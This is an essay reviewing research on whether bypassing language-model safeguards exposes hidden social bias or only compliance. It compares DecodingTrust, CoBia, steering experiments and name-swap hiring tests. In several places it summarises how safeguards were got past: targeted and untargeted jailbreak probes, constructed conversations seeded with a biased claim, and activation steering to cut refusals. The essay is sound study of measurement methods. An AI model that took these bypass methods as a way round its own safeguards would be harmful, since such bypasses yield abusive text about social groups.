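Some criticism of the incentives in jailbreak research comes from within the field. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post on the machine-learning commentary site ICLR Blogposts, Rando complains that researchers keep looking for marginally higher success rates instead of trying to understand why safeguards fail. Rando compares this to the way research teams competed for small gains in accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. The post is about jailbreaks in general and doesn't discuss bias studies.

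Chouldechova and colleagues give a good example of how misleading these rates can be. If a request succeeds once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

A researcher who counts the best of 392 attempts can report a far higher success rate than one who tries once, even if the method is no better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreaks may have added very little beyond what repetition achieves.

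Even an accurately measured success rate may not measure bias. The percentages for Llama 3 in the table above pool all 20 groups, which include men and white people as well as Jews and immigrants. They measure how readily the model wrote violent text, but not whether it treated some groups worse than others. Dutta and colleagues present combining a jailbreak with a bias audit as their new method, and their short paper reports no human check of the judge's labels. That is acceptable if the aim is to prove that a model can produce such text, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof" and accept as a legitimate use of red teaming. But a claim about bias needs a comparison between groups and a clear definition of what counts as biased.

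Rando's post includes replies from colleagues, who argue that small improvements may build a community that later makes larger discoveries, and that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work. Rando largely accepts these points but would still prefer that people work on more promising problems.

His own standard, however, doesn't suit bias research well. He wants jailbreak papers to reveal new kinds of vulnerability, whereas a bias researcher would usually do better with a familiar bypass whose side effects others have already studied. But familiar bypasses are the ones providers are most likely to have blocked, so researchers who want to test the latest closed models may need a new one whether or not reviewers reward it.

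## Whether a bypassed model shows its own bias

Suppose a researcher bypasses a model's safeguards and the model writes something hateful about immigrants. One explanation is that the model already tended to write such things, and the bypass removed whatever was holding the tendency back. The other is that the researcher asked for hateful text and the model followed the request, as it would have followed a request for a poem.

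A model that has learned from a large part of the web can imitate a bigot, just as a novelist can write one, so hateful text alone doesn't show whether a bypass has released the model's own tendency or the model is complying with a request. If the bypass releases a tendency, loosening the model's restrictions should be enough to bring it out, and different bypasses should reveal hostility towards roughly the same groups. If the model is complying, its answers should vary with the request, insulting whichever group the request names. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the question is how much of the hateful text each accounts for.

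### Telling the model whom to be biased against

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a way that helps to separate release from compliance. They wrote 48 stereotyped statements on 16 topics, such as leadership and ability in science, and inserted each of 24 social groups into every statement. They then asked each model 25 times to agree or disagree with each of the resulting 1,152 statements.

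The researchers repeated the test under three kinds of background instructions. The benign instructions did nothing to encourage bias. An untargeted probe loosened the model's restrictions on offensive content without telling it to be biased against anyone in particular. A targeted probe loosened the restrictions and also told the model to be biased against the group in the statement. The score was the share of the 25 answers that agreed with the statement, so it ran from 0 to 1. On average it changed as follows:

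| Change in instructions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| From benign to untargeted | +0.008 | +0.057 |
| From untargeted to targeted | +0.346 | +0.535 |

About 98% of the total increase in GPT-3.5's scores, and 90% of the increase in GPT-4's, came only when the instructions told the model to be biased. This looks much more like the models following instructions than revealing a bias they already had. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's scores rose more because it follows instructions more precisely, which also fits this explanation.

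A low score under an untargeted probe doesn't rule out release, because the probe may have been too weak to get past the safeguards. But another result also favours compliance. Only 12 of the 24 groups were traditional targets of the stereotypes, and the other 12 were there for comparison. Wang and colleagues observed that both models were about equally biased towards the two sets. A model releasing stereotypes it had learned should have agreed more often when the statement named a group that people stereotype that way. The observation comes from reading colour-coded charts, though, so it could miss a modest difference.

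The scores are also an imperfect measure of prejudice. Under benign instructions, GPT-4 never agreed with a statement that gay people have HIV, but it agreed 17% of the time when the statement was about women and 35% when it was about men. Some men do have HIV, so agreement may just reflect a literal reading of a badly worded statement. Safeguards probably contributed to the zero for gay people, since Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the models more carefully on certain groups and topics. In rare cases, GPT-4's agreement was sarcastic and mocked the stereotype.

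Both models are now old, but later work has repeated the comparison on others. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, used it on small open-weight models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers have trained further to work through a problem before answering. A judge model decided whether each answer expressed a stereotype:

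| Type of model | Benign instructions | Untargeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.91% | 1.82% |
| Trained on written-out reasoning | 4.46% | 6.85% |
| Trained by rewarding good reasoning | 14.40% | 11.15% |
| Trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model | 10.50% | 8.75% |

In three of the four rows, the untargeted probe reduced stereotyping. A targeted probe raised the ordinary models' stereotyping rate to 26.55%. So for these models, too, permission to be offensive brought out very little bias, while an instruction to be biased had a large effect.

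Kini and colleagues interpret the 11.15% as a sign that reward-trained models are especially vulnerable to jailbreaks that don't name a target. That interpretation seems wrong, because the same models stereotyped even more often under benign instructions, so their bias was already visible without a bypass. Only the models trained on written-out reasoning had results that look at all like release, and their stereotyping increased by 2.39 percentage points.

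A targeted probe can also be less effective than an untargeted one. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) first asked models whether various scenarios were biased. For the scenarios a model called biased, they then measured how often adversarial instructions made it change its answer to unbiased. Targeting the probe raised this rate from 7.42% to 22.07% for Llama 3.1 70B but lowered it from 9.56% to 2.58% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

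The smaller model's rate fell partly because the model refused more often, which doesn't make it fairer. It refused 51.14% of the time under the targeted probe, compared with 5.46% under the untargeted one, presumably because the more hostile instructions triggered its safeguards. But the rate also fell among the scenarios that the model did judge, from about 10.1% to 5.3%. A researcher who used only targeted probes would conclude that the 70B model was much worse than the 8B model, while one who used only untargeted probes would conclude that it was slightly better.

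### One model, many bias rates

The CoBia experiments, published by Nikeghbal and colleagues in October 2025, show how much a measured bias rate can depend on the bypass. The experiments tested 11 models from nine organisations on 2,841 entries from existing collections of stereotypes. Each entry paired one of 112 social groups with a negative trait. Because 1,824 entries concerned gender and only 116 concerned religion, the main results are averages across six categories, with each category counting equally.

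The researchers placed each model in a constructed conversation that already contained a biased claim, then checked whether the model rejected or elaborated on the claim. They used two conversation formats. For comparison, they also asked about the same groups and traits directly, with a role-play and with a widely known general-purpose jailbreak.

Three automated judges labelled the answers. The main judge looked for agreement with the biased opinion or for derogatory content. A second judge, which I'll call the logic judge, looked at whether the answer supported or contradicted the opinion. The third was Granite Guardian, an IBM model trained to detect risky content. These are the shares of answers that each judge marked as biased for Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from late 2024:

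| Method | Main judge | Logic judge | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19.62% | 24.78% | 13.18% |
| Role-play | 2.35% | 19.60% | 14.91% |
| Known jailbreak | 42.13% | 30.62% | 38.00% |
| Constructed conversation, format A | 77.13% | 69.45% | 33.56% |
| Constructed conversation, format B | 72.53% | 56.69% | 28.11% |

According to the main judge, the model's rate ranged from 2.35% to 77.13%, depending on the bypass. Some spread would be expected even if every bypass released the same tendency, because some get past more refusals than others. But that can't explain why the role-play gave a far lower rate than simply asking. In the role-play, the model played a scholar who explains where stereotypes come from, which invites a critical answer. The constructed conversations push in the opposite direction, because the model has to contradict what came before to reject the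 claim. In both cases the model seems to have gone along with the situation the researchers set up.

Changing the bypass can even reverse a comparison between models. In format A, the main judge marked 61.22% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as biased, compared with 16.24% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. With the known jailbreak, the figures were 0.84% for Llama and 64.91% for Gemma. It makes little sense to ask which model has more hidden bias if the answer depends on the jailbreak used.

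DeepSeek V2's results also suggest that compliance affects the scores. Its rate was 16.54% for direct questions and 17.94% and 15.61% for the two conversation formats, so the bypass apparently revealed nothing. But Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the model often failed to follow the instructions and gave long, vague answers, which the judges tended to mark as unbiased. A model can therefore look fair on a test like this because it follows instructions poorly.

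### Judges that disagree

The main judge scored the answers at 77.13%, while Granite Guardian scored the same answers at 33.56%. Those figures weight each category equally. With each entry weighted equally, they are 71.34% and 30.02%, so the judges must have disagreed about at least 41% of the answers.

Raw agreement can make judges look more reliable than they are. Across a random sample of outputs from all the settings, Granite Guardian agreed with the main judge 67% of the time, but most of those outputs were unbiased, so the judges would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then

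*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here was 0.16, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 61% of the time.

Four graduate students checked 300 outputs each, two using the main judge's instructions and two using the logic judge's. Agreement was moderate in both cases, at 0.54 and 0.55 on a variant of kappa. The average kappa between the students and Granite Guardian was only 0.10, which is a reason to distrust Granite Guardian's lower figures. Nikeghbal and colleagues think those figures may reflect its training on shorter texts. The check doesn't establish that the main judge's figure of 77.13% is accurate, because it covered a small mixture of outputs from every model and method.

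Nikeghbal and colleagues looked at cases where the main judge and the logic judge disagreed about an answer to the known jailbreak. The logic judge matched the majority of the four students in 83% of them. Many of the answers that the main judge had flagged were crude or offensive but not biased against the group in question. For Gemma, switching to the logic judge reduced the jailbreak's rate from 64.91% to 21.29%, so much of what looked like hidden prejudice may have been crude or offensive language.

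However, the logic judge was instructed to count an answer as biased if it linked the negative trait to causes such as poverty or past discrimination, unless the answer also rejected the opinion. It could therefore count ordinary sociological explanations as biased. The main judge and the logic judge both ran on Llama 3.3 70B, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The same model also helped to prepare the test material and was one of the 11 models tested, so it judged its own answers.

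Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should define what they want to measure before they choose a judge, and treat the judge as an imperfect stand-in for that definition. They also warn that a precise definition can still be useless, such as one that counts an answer as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". In CoBia, the judges applied different definitions as well as making different mistakes. Averaging their scores wouldn't solve this, because the average wouldn't correspond to any definition of bias.

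The experiment does support the weaker conclusion that the constructed conversations made Llama 3.3 70B produce more objectionable answers, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. All three judges found more bias in the model's answers in both conversation formats than in its answers to direct questions. For format A, the increase was about 20 percentage points according to Granite Guardian, 45 according to the logic judge and 58 according to the main judge.

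But this doesn't show whether the extra answers came from the model's own bias or from compliance with the prompt, because the entries pair each group with traits that people already attribute to it, and the experiment didn't try the same traits on other groups. If Llama will defend a negative claim about Mexicans, we'd want to know whether it will defend the same claim about Canadians. CoBia also found the highest rates for national origin, but the traits differed between categories, so that could reflect the traits more than the groups.

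### A request for toxic text

The same problem is starker in the Llama 3 audit by Dutta and colleagues (2025), where the model wrote violent text in more than half of its answers even without the bypass. The rate was about 10 percentage points higher with the bypass.

With or without the bypass, the request gave the model a negative statement about the group and asked it to make the statement more toxic. A model with no tendency to produce toxic text in other situations could still produce it here by following the instruction. The unbypassed condition is a good control for the effect of the bypass, but it doesn't control for the effect of asking for toxicity.

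Dutta and colleagues conclude that the bypass exposes Llama 3's vulnerabilities more effectively, which is a fair claim about safeguards. Their title makes the broader claim of revealing "what lies beneath the guardrails". The 10-point increase shows that the bypass made Llama 3 somewhat more likely to write violent text. The share of answers with phrases about what "should" or "must" happen nearly doubled, from 10.82% to 20.67%, so the bypass also changed the style of the text. Disturbing a model's input or internal activity can make its answers less accurate or coherent, and some strange output may be a side effect of this.

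The published results pool all 20 groups, but the researchers could have checked whether the bypass raised some groups' rates more than others'. With 1,000 answers per group in each condition, a difference of about six points would have stood out from chance. For example, a 20-point increase in violent text about Jews and a 2-point increase in violent text about men would have been much more informative than an overall increase of 10 points.

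### Comparing groups with and without the bypass

A better experiment would send the same requests about a target group and a reference group, both with and without the bypass. This is called a two-by-two design because it produces four rates. Here is an invented example of the share of requests that lead to a biased answer:

| | Target group | Reference group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bypass | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
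| With the bypass | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Increase | 58 points | 57 points | 1 point |

The bypass raised the rate for the target group by 58 points, from 2% to 60%, and the rate for the reference group by 57 points. Since the model is supposedly not biased against the reference group, compliance with the request is a much better explanation than bias for 57 points of the target group's increase. Someone who saw only the target group's figures might think that the bypass had uncovered an enormous hidden bias.

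It's less obvious what happened to the bias itself. The gap doubled, from 1 point to 2. Relative to the overall rate, however, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. We can see this by comparing odds, which are the number of biased answers divided by the number of other outcomes. Without the bypass, the odds ratio is

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 2.0

With the bypass, it is

(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 1.1

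An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, so the bypass doubled the bias measured in percentage points but nearly eliminated it measured by the odds ratio. The percentage-point gap is more useful for estimating how many extra biased answers the target group would receive. The odds ratio better shows how strongly the model's behaviour depends on the group, because the percentage-point gap tends to be small when both rates are close to zero. Researchers should report all four rates so that readers can calculate both measures.

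Research on refusals has a similar problem, because a model can refuse more of the harmful requests just by refusing more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models using signal detection theory, which separates a model's general willingness to refuse from its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. "Response bias" in the title means that general willingness, not prejudice. Changing the models' background instructions mostly affected their willingness to refuse.

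The same mathematics can be applied to the invented example. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, and let *T* and *R* be the rates for the target and reference groups. Then

separation = *z*(*T*) − *z*(*R*)

readiness = (*z*(*T*) + *z*(*R*)) / 2

Readiness measures how easily the model produces biased text about either of the two groups, and separation measures how differently it treats them. By these measures, the bypassed model produced biased text much more easily, with readiness rising from −2.19 to 0.23, but it treated the two groups more alike, with separation falling from 0.27 to 0.05.

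The results would look very different if the bypass had released a bias specifically against the target group. Suppose the rates with the bypass had been 60% for the target group and 20% for the reference group. The gap would have grown from 1 point to 40, and the odds ratio from 2 to 6. Compliance alone couldn't easily explain these increases, since the requests were the same apart from the name of the group.

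Sample size also matters. With 1,000 requests per group, chance could easily produce a 2-point gap between 60% and 58%. The researchers would need nearly 5,000 requests per group to barely distinguish a gap that small from zero.

Unequal safeguards can make even a large change misleading. Khorramrouz and Levy found that models refuse hostile requests about some groups more than others, so a bypass has more refusals to remove for the well-protected groups. Consider another invented case, with 1,000 requests for each group:

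| | Target, no bypass | Reference, no bypass | Target, bypass | Reference, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 900 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased answers | 60 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Biased share of requests | 6% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Biased share of answers | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The target group's rate rose by 54 points and the reference group's by only 30 because the bypass removed extra protection that the target group had been getting. The model was equally biased towards both groups whenever it answered, so the larger rise doesn't show that the bypass released extra bias towards the target group. Researchers therefore need to report refusals and the biased share of answers for each of the four cells.

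A very strong bypass can be a poor tool for studying bias. If it gets a model to write abuse about every group 99% of the time, almost no difference between groups can appear. Someone who wants hateful text would prefer that bypass, but a researcher would learn more from one that sometimes lets the model refuse or write something milder.

Researchers should also make the same requests about a reference group, including requests based on stereotypes about the target group. If a model agrees that women are bad at mathematics and also agrees that men are, it is probably just agreeing with whatever it is told. Wang and colleagues came close to this design by inserting all 24 groups into every statement and varying the instructions, but they reported most of their results as averages.

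### Letting the model choose the group

Researchers can also reduce the role of compliance by not telling the model which group to pick. Himelstein and colleagues did this with their ten-group questions, and used steering, a temporary change to the model's internals, to reduce refusals. Compliance can explain why a steered model answers a question about strong job candidates, but not why Llama 3.1 8B chose Americans about nine times as often as an even split among ten nationalities would produce.

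This is probably the best evidence for release. Still, a preference for Americans might have little to do with how the model rates their ability, since a model trained on a lot of American text might choose Americans for almost anything. Himelstein and colleagues included neutral descriptions, such as a person who takes walks, to account for this. The important comparison is between how often the model chooses Americans as strong job candidates and how often it chooses them as people who take walks.

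They also tested whether jailbreaks and steering add biases of their own. They trained one kind of jailbreak twice on the same material, and the two versions produced clearly different patterns of preference in the same models. If both versions had only revealed an existing bias, the patterns should have been similar. Steering was more consistent, since versions based on different samples of requests led to similar answers. That makes it a better instrument than the jailbreak, although a consistent method can still distort the results in the same way every time.

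To check for this, the researchers ran the BBQ stereotype test on Llama 3.1 8B with and without steering. The bias scores hardly changed; the score for physical appearance, for example, went from 15.51 to 15.13. But steering reduced refusals on the ambiguous questions only from 73% to 69%, so most of the answers it was supposed to reveal stayed hidden. When the researchers removed the option to decline, steering cut refusals from 69% to 37%, and more extreme biases appeared. These could be hidden biases coming out or an effect of forcing the model to choose. We can't tell which from the stable scores in the first test, because steering removed so few refusals there.

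In another check, the researchers examined the models' internal activity without steering. They gave a model questions it had refused, paired either with the answers it preferred under steering or with other answers. The two kinds of pairs produced clearly different activity, which suggests that the preference was connected to something already in the model. However, the preferred answers may also have named different groups from the others, and a model could represent "American" and "Iranian" differently without preferring either.

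### Whether forced answers resemble normal ones

Research on political opinions gives more direct evidence about forcing a model to answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied a questionnaire with 62 political statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that gave this questionnaire to language models, 10 pressed the models to choose one of the four. One described this as giving a model the freedom to show its "inherent biases".

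Röttger and colleagues first gave the questionnaire to ten models without pressing them for an answer. Four never gave a valid answer, and the model that did so most often still failed about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. A researcher who treats all invalid answers as concealed opinions would be ignoring their content.

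The type of pressure also mattered. GPT-4 kept giving invalid answers under every approach tried, while Mistral 7B complied every time. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the instructions became more manipulative, which resembles the small Llama model's response to targeted probes in Liu and Chu's study. The same pressure can therefore produce different sets of answers from different models.

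The researchers then compared multiple-choice answers with short written pieces, such as blog posts, by GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in writing on any statement. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. For example, asking for GPT-3.5's "view" instead of its "thoughts" could turn agreement into disagreement.

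The written pieces don't reveal the models' natural opinions either, since the researchers still told the models to take a clear stance. The study covered politics and models from 2023, so its exact figures don't apply to research on social bias. But the problem may be worse there, because forced-choice questions about social groups often exclude the right answer. A thoughtful person could agree or disagree that the rich pay too much tax, but if the question is which nationality is most likely to commit fraud, the right answer is usually that you can't tell from nationality. If researchers rule that answer out, the model has to name a nationality whether or not it is biased.

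Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims about how a model behaves in a particular setting, not global claims about its values. For CoBia, a local claim would be that Llama 3.3 70B often defended negative claims about groups after an invented conversation had introduced those claims. A claim about the model's own bias needs more evidence, such as the same difference between groups appearing under several bypasses, with different wordings, and in ordinary answers where those are available. Röttger and colleagues found some statements on which the models kept the same position however they were asked, so this kind of consistency is possible.

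More recent models also give very different results on different tasks. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who all work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested seven models without bypassing their safeguards. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1. The researchers recorded refusals separately and then calculated the share of answers that followed the stereotype, where 50% meant no overall preference.

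When GPT-5.4-mini was asked to decide which of two groups should receive authority or resources, it refused 22.9% of the time, and every answer it gave followed the stereotype. When it was asked to complete sentences, it refused 1.6% of the time, and 57.4% of its answers followed the stereotype. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, 15.6% of its answers followed the stereotype and most went against it.

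Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training moves bias from obvious tests to less obvious ones. GPT-5.4-mini's results don't fully fit that conclusion, because its answers were far more stereotyped on the obvious test. They do show why it's useful to count refusals separately from answers. On the decision task, counting refusals as fair answers would have given a score of 77.1% and hidden the fact that the model never chose against the stereotype. The researchers found this without a bypass, because the model answered more than three-quarters of the questions when asked directly.

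## What can be learned about bias without bypassing safeguards

If ordinary tests usually work as well as the one Kumar and colleagues ran on GPT-5.4-mini, researchers have little reason to bypass safeguards. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) sorts indirect tests into word associations, writing tasks and decisions. *StereoTales* shows how much bias a writing task can reveal. The other methods also detect bias, but each misses some of it.

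### Judging people by their dialect

In a matched-guise experiment, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. Linguists use it to study prejudices that people might not admit to. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took tweets in African American English and versions in standard American English with the same meaning, and measured how likely a model was to describe each writer as, for example, "intelligent" or "lazy". They also used tweets in the two dialects that differed in meaning, and none of the requests mentioned race.

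They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. Asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words such as "passionate" and "intelligent". When it had only the dialect to go on, its strongest associations included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), also reports hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written:

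| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

A tweet is not a valid basis for convicting a defendant, so the conviction rates mean little on their own. But the models had to make the same forced choice for both dialects, so that constraint can't easily explain the gaps between them. Differences in topic between some of the texts might contribute, although the researchers report consistent results when the meanings matched. The models also tended to match African American English with less prestigious jobs. This association explained about 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs.

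Another possibility is that models respond negatively to any writing that is rare in their training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an estimate that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major training datasets. However, Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and neither explained the results. Larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, which unfamiliarity does not easily explain.

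The most important result for the debate about bypassing is a comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The researchers scored the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans as a named group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for speakers of the dialect, a change small enough to be chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. The figures show only that the training improved answers about the named group and left answers about dialect speakers about the same. Still, this is the effect that supporters of bypassing say safeguards have, and the researchers found it without a bypass.

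These models are old, but the pattern has turned up in newer ones. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, had ten open-weight models judge people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They wrote each of 260 statements in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. For each adjective, they calculated

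*q* = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard American English)

with an adjustment for the adjective's length. If a model gives "unreliable" a probability of 2% after one dialect and 1% after standard American English, *q* is about 0.69. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, did better than standard American English when the person was a prospective tenant but worse in closer relationships. So the models weren't simply penalising everything Nigerian. A language model produced the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so they may exaggerate the features that models expect.

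Probabilities can reveal an association that would never appear in a model's output. But *q* would also be 0.69 if the two probabilities were 0.002% and 0.001%, and then hardly any user would see the adjective.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked a Llama model, a DeepSeek model and a small OpenAI model to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated tweets in African American English lower for intelligence, politeness and articulation. The gap grew when a model was given both dialect versions of a tweet side by side, as it might be when ranking job candidates, though other Llama models didn't consistently show this.

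Labeling the tweets by dialect widened the gap further, which Kondapally and colleagues describe as contrary to the earlier work. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues used labeled tweets. A model could have learned to describe African Americans favorably without learning to rate their English fairly.

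Dialect tests work only for groups with a recognisable way of writing, so they are of little use for studying bias against disabled people or most religious groups.

### Word associations

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, borrowed from a psychological test that measures how quickly people connect groups with good or bad words. Their version gives a model a list of words and asks it to attach one of two names or group labels to each. For a test of gender and work, the score is

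bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

Suppose there are seven words about home and seven about work. If the model gives Julia six of the home words and two of the work words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time.

One study used a word test on eight models from 2023 and 2024 and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, even though GPT-4 looked almost perfectly fair on three standard bias tests. None of the models refused the word test, which is strong evidence against the claim that researchers have to bypass safeguards to get an answer.

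The strongest racial associations need careful interpretation, though, because they came from the words "black" and "white", which Sun and colleagues showed a model may treat as colours. The association with negative words was weaker when the researchers used African names.

An association matters more if it affects what a model does. Bai and colleagues therefore had models write short profiles of two people and then assign them to two roles. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white one for an executive job. The task required giving one person the worse job, but an unbiased model would have split the assignments evenly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, it was less biased. It said yes to female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

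The models refused 20% of these decision tasks, most often when the subject was guilt or weapons, so even a mild test can lose data on the most serious stereotypes.

For GPT-4, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. If the probability of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. But the researchers put both tasks in the same request, so GPT-4 may partly have been staying consistent with the word pairings it had just written. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely matched the content of the word tests, so the link to an ordinary hiring decision is probably weaker.

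Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. These are the average scores across 15 stereotypes:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
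| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop. The Claude row is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations between words unrelated to social groups. This suggests that reasoning allowed Claude's safety training to reduce the stereotypes, and didn't just weaken associations in general.

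If so, indirect tests may become less revealing as models reason more. A low score could mean that a model is less biased or that it recognises the test. But if a product always reasons before it answers, the score with reasoning better indicates what users will experience.

### Changing only the name

The hiring tests by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran found small gaps or none in recent models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that a test can also find no gap because it is too simple. The researchers gave models real résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every request included one of four instructions to avoid discrimination. When the requests included little other information, the models treated the groups almost equally.

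Then the researchers added the name of a company, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of between 6 and 9 points when asked for a simple yes or no. Asking those commercial models to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

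When gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Bai and colleagues found the opposite when GPT-4 assigned executive and secretarial jobs. A researcher who bypassed a model's safeguards to look for hostility towards Black people would probably not have predicted this result.

To test whether the companies' praise of diversity influenced the models, the researchers removed that language from Meta's description, and the gaps remained. Every request also contained an instruction against discrimination, so they can't rule out that these instructions led the models to overcorrect.

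The bias showed up only when the researchers compared applications that were identical except for race or gender. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed it. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which changing the race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Tests like this find disparities only in the tasks and groups that someone thinks to test. Karvonen and Marks looked at two races and two genders, and most of their requests had no detailed job description. But an employer could repeat the test with its own instructions and job advertisements, and the result would apply directly to its applicants.

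### Changing how the model represents race

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by changing the open-weight models' internal activity, which can be written as a long list of numbers. They ran each model on a separate set of texts in which only the race or gender varied, and averaged the activity for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly represents race or gender inside the model.

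Let *v* be the activity at some point in the model, *u* the direction for race (scaled to length 1) and *m* the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The change is

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) × *u*

Here *v* · *u* is the applicant's position along the direction. If white applicants average 4 and Black applicants average 2, the midpoint is 3, and the formula moves every applicant to 3. The rest of the activity stays the same, so the model can still use the applicant's experience and skills. The researchers made this change at every layer of the model, for both race and gender.

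It usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Most of the models performed only slightly worse afterward. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's fell by 3.7.

Besides reducing a disparity, the method can help identify its cause. In one test, the researchers removed applicants' names and varied only the college in their alumni affiliation. Models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges, possibly because of the colleges' prestige or location. But neutralising the race direction, which had been derived from different texts, greatly reduced the gap, so the models were probably inferring race from the college.

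Himelstein and colleagues changed models' internal activity to get past refusals. Karvonen and Marks left the safeguards in place and needed no offensive text, but their method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

### The Bias-a-Thon

A contest at Penn State tested how much bias people can find without technical methods. For three weeks in late 2023, 52 students and staff submitted 75 requests that had produced biased answers from eight AI tools, including image generators. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, left out nine entries, mostly for poor quality, and retested the other 66 on nine language models. They counted 53 as reproducible and sorted the results into eight kinds of bias: gender, race or religion, age, disability, language, history, culture and politics.

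Many of the entries were requests that anyone might make. One participant asked for ten love stories, and none featured a gay couple. Another asked for a picture of academics winning awards at a computer science conference, and it showed only men. Penn State reports that the winning entry found that models judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne, a bias that few researchers would have thought to look for.

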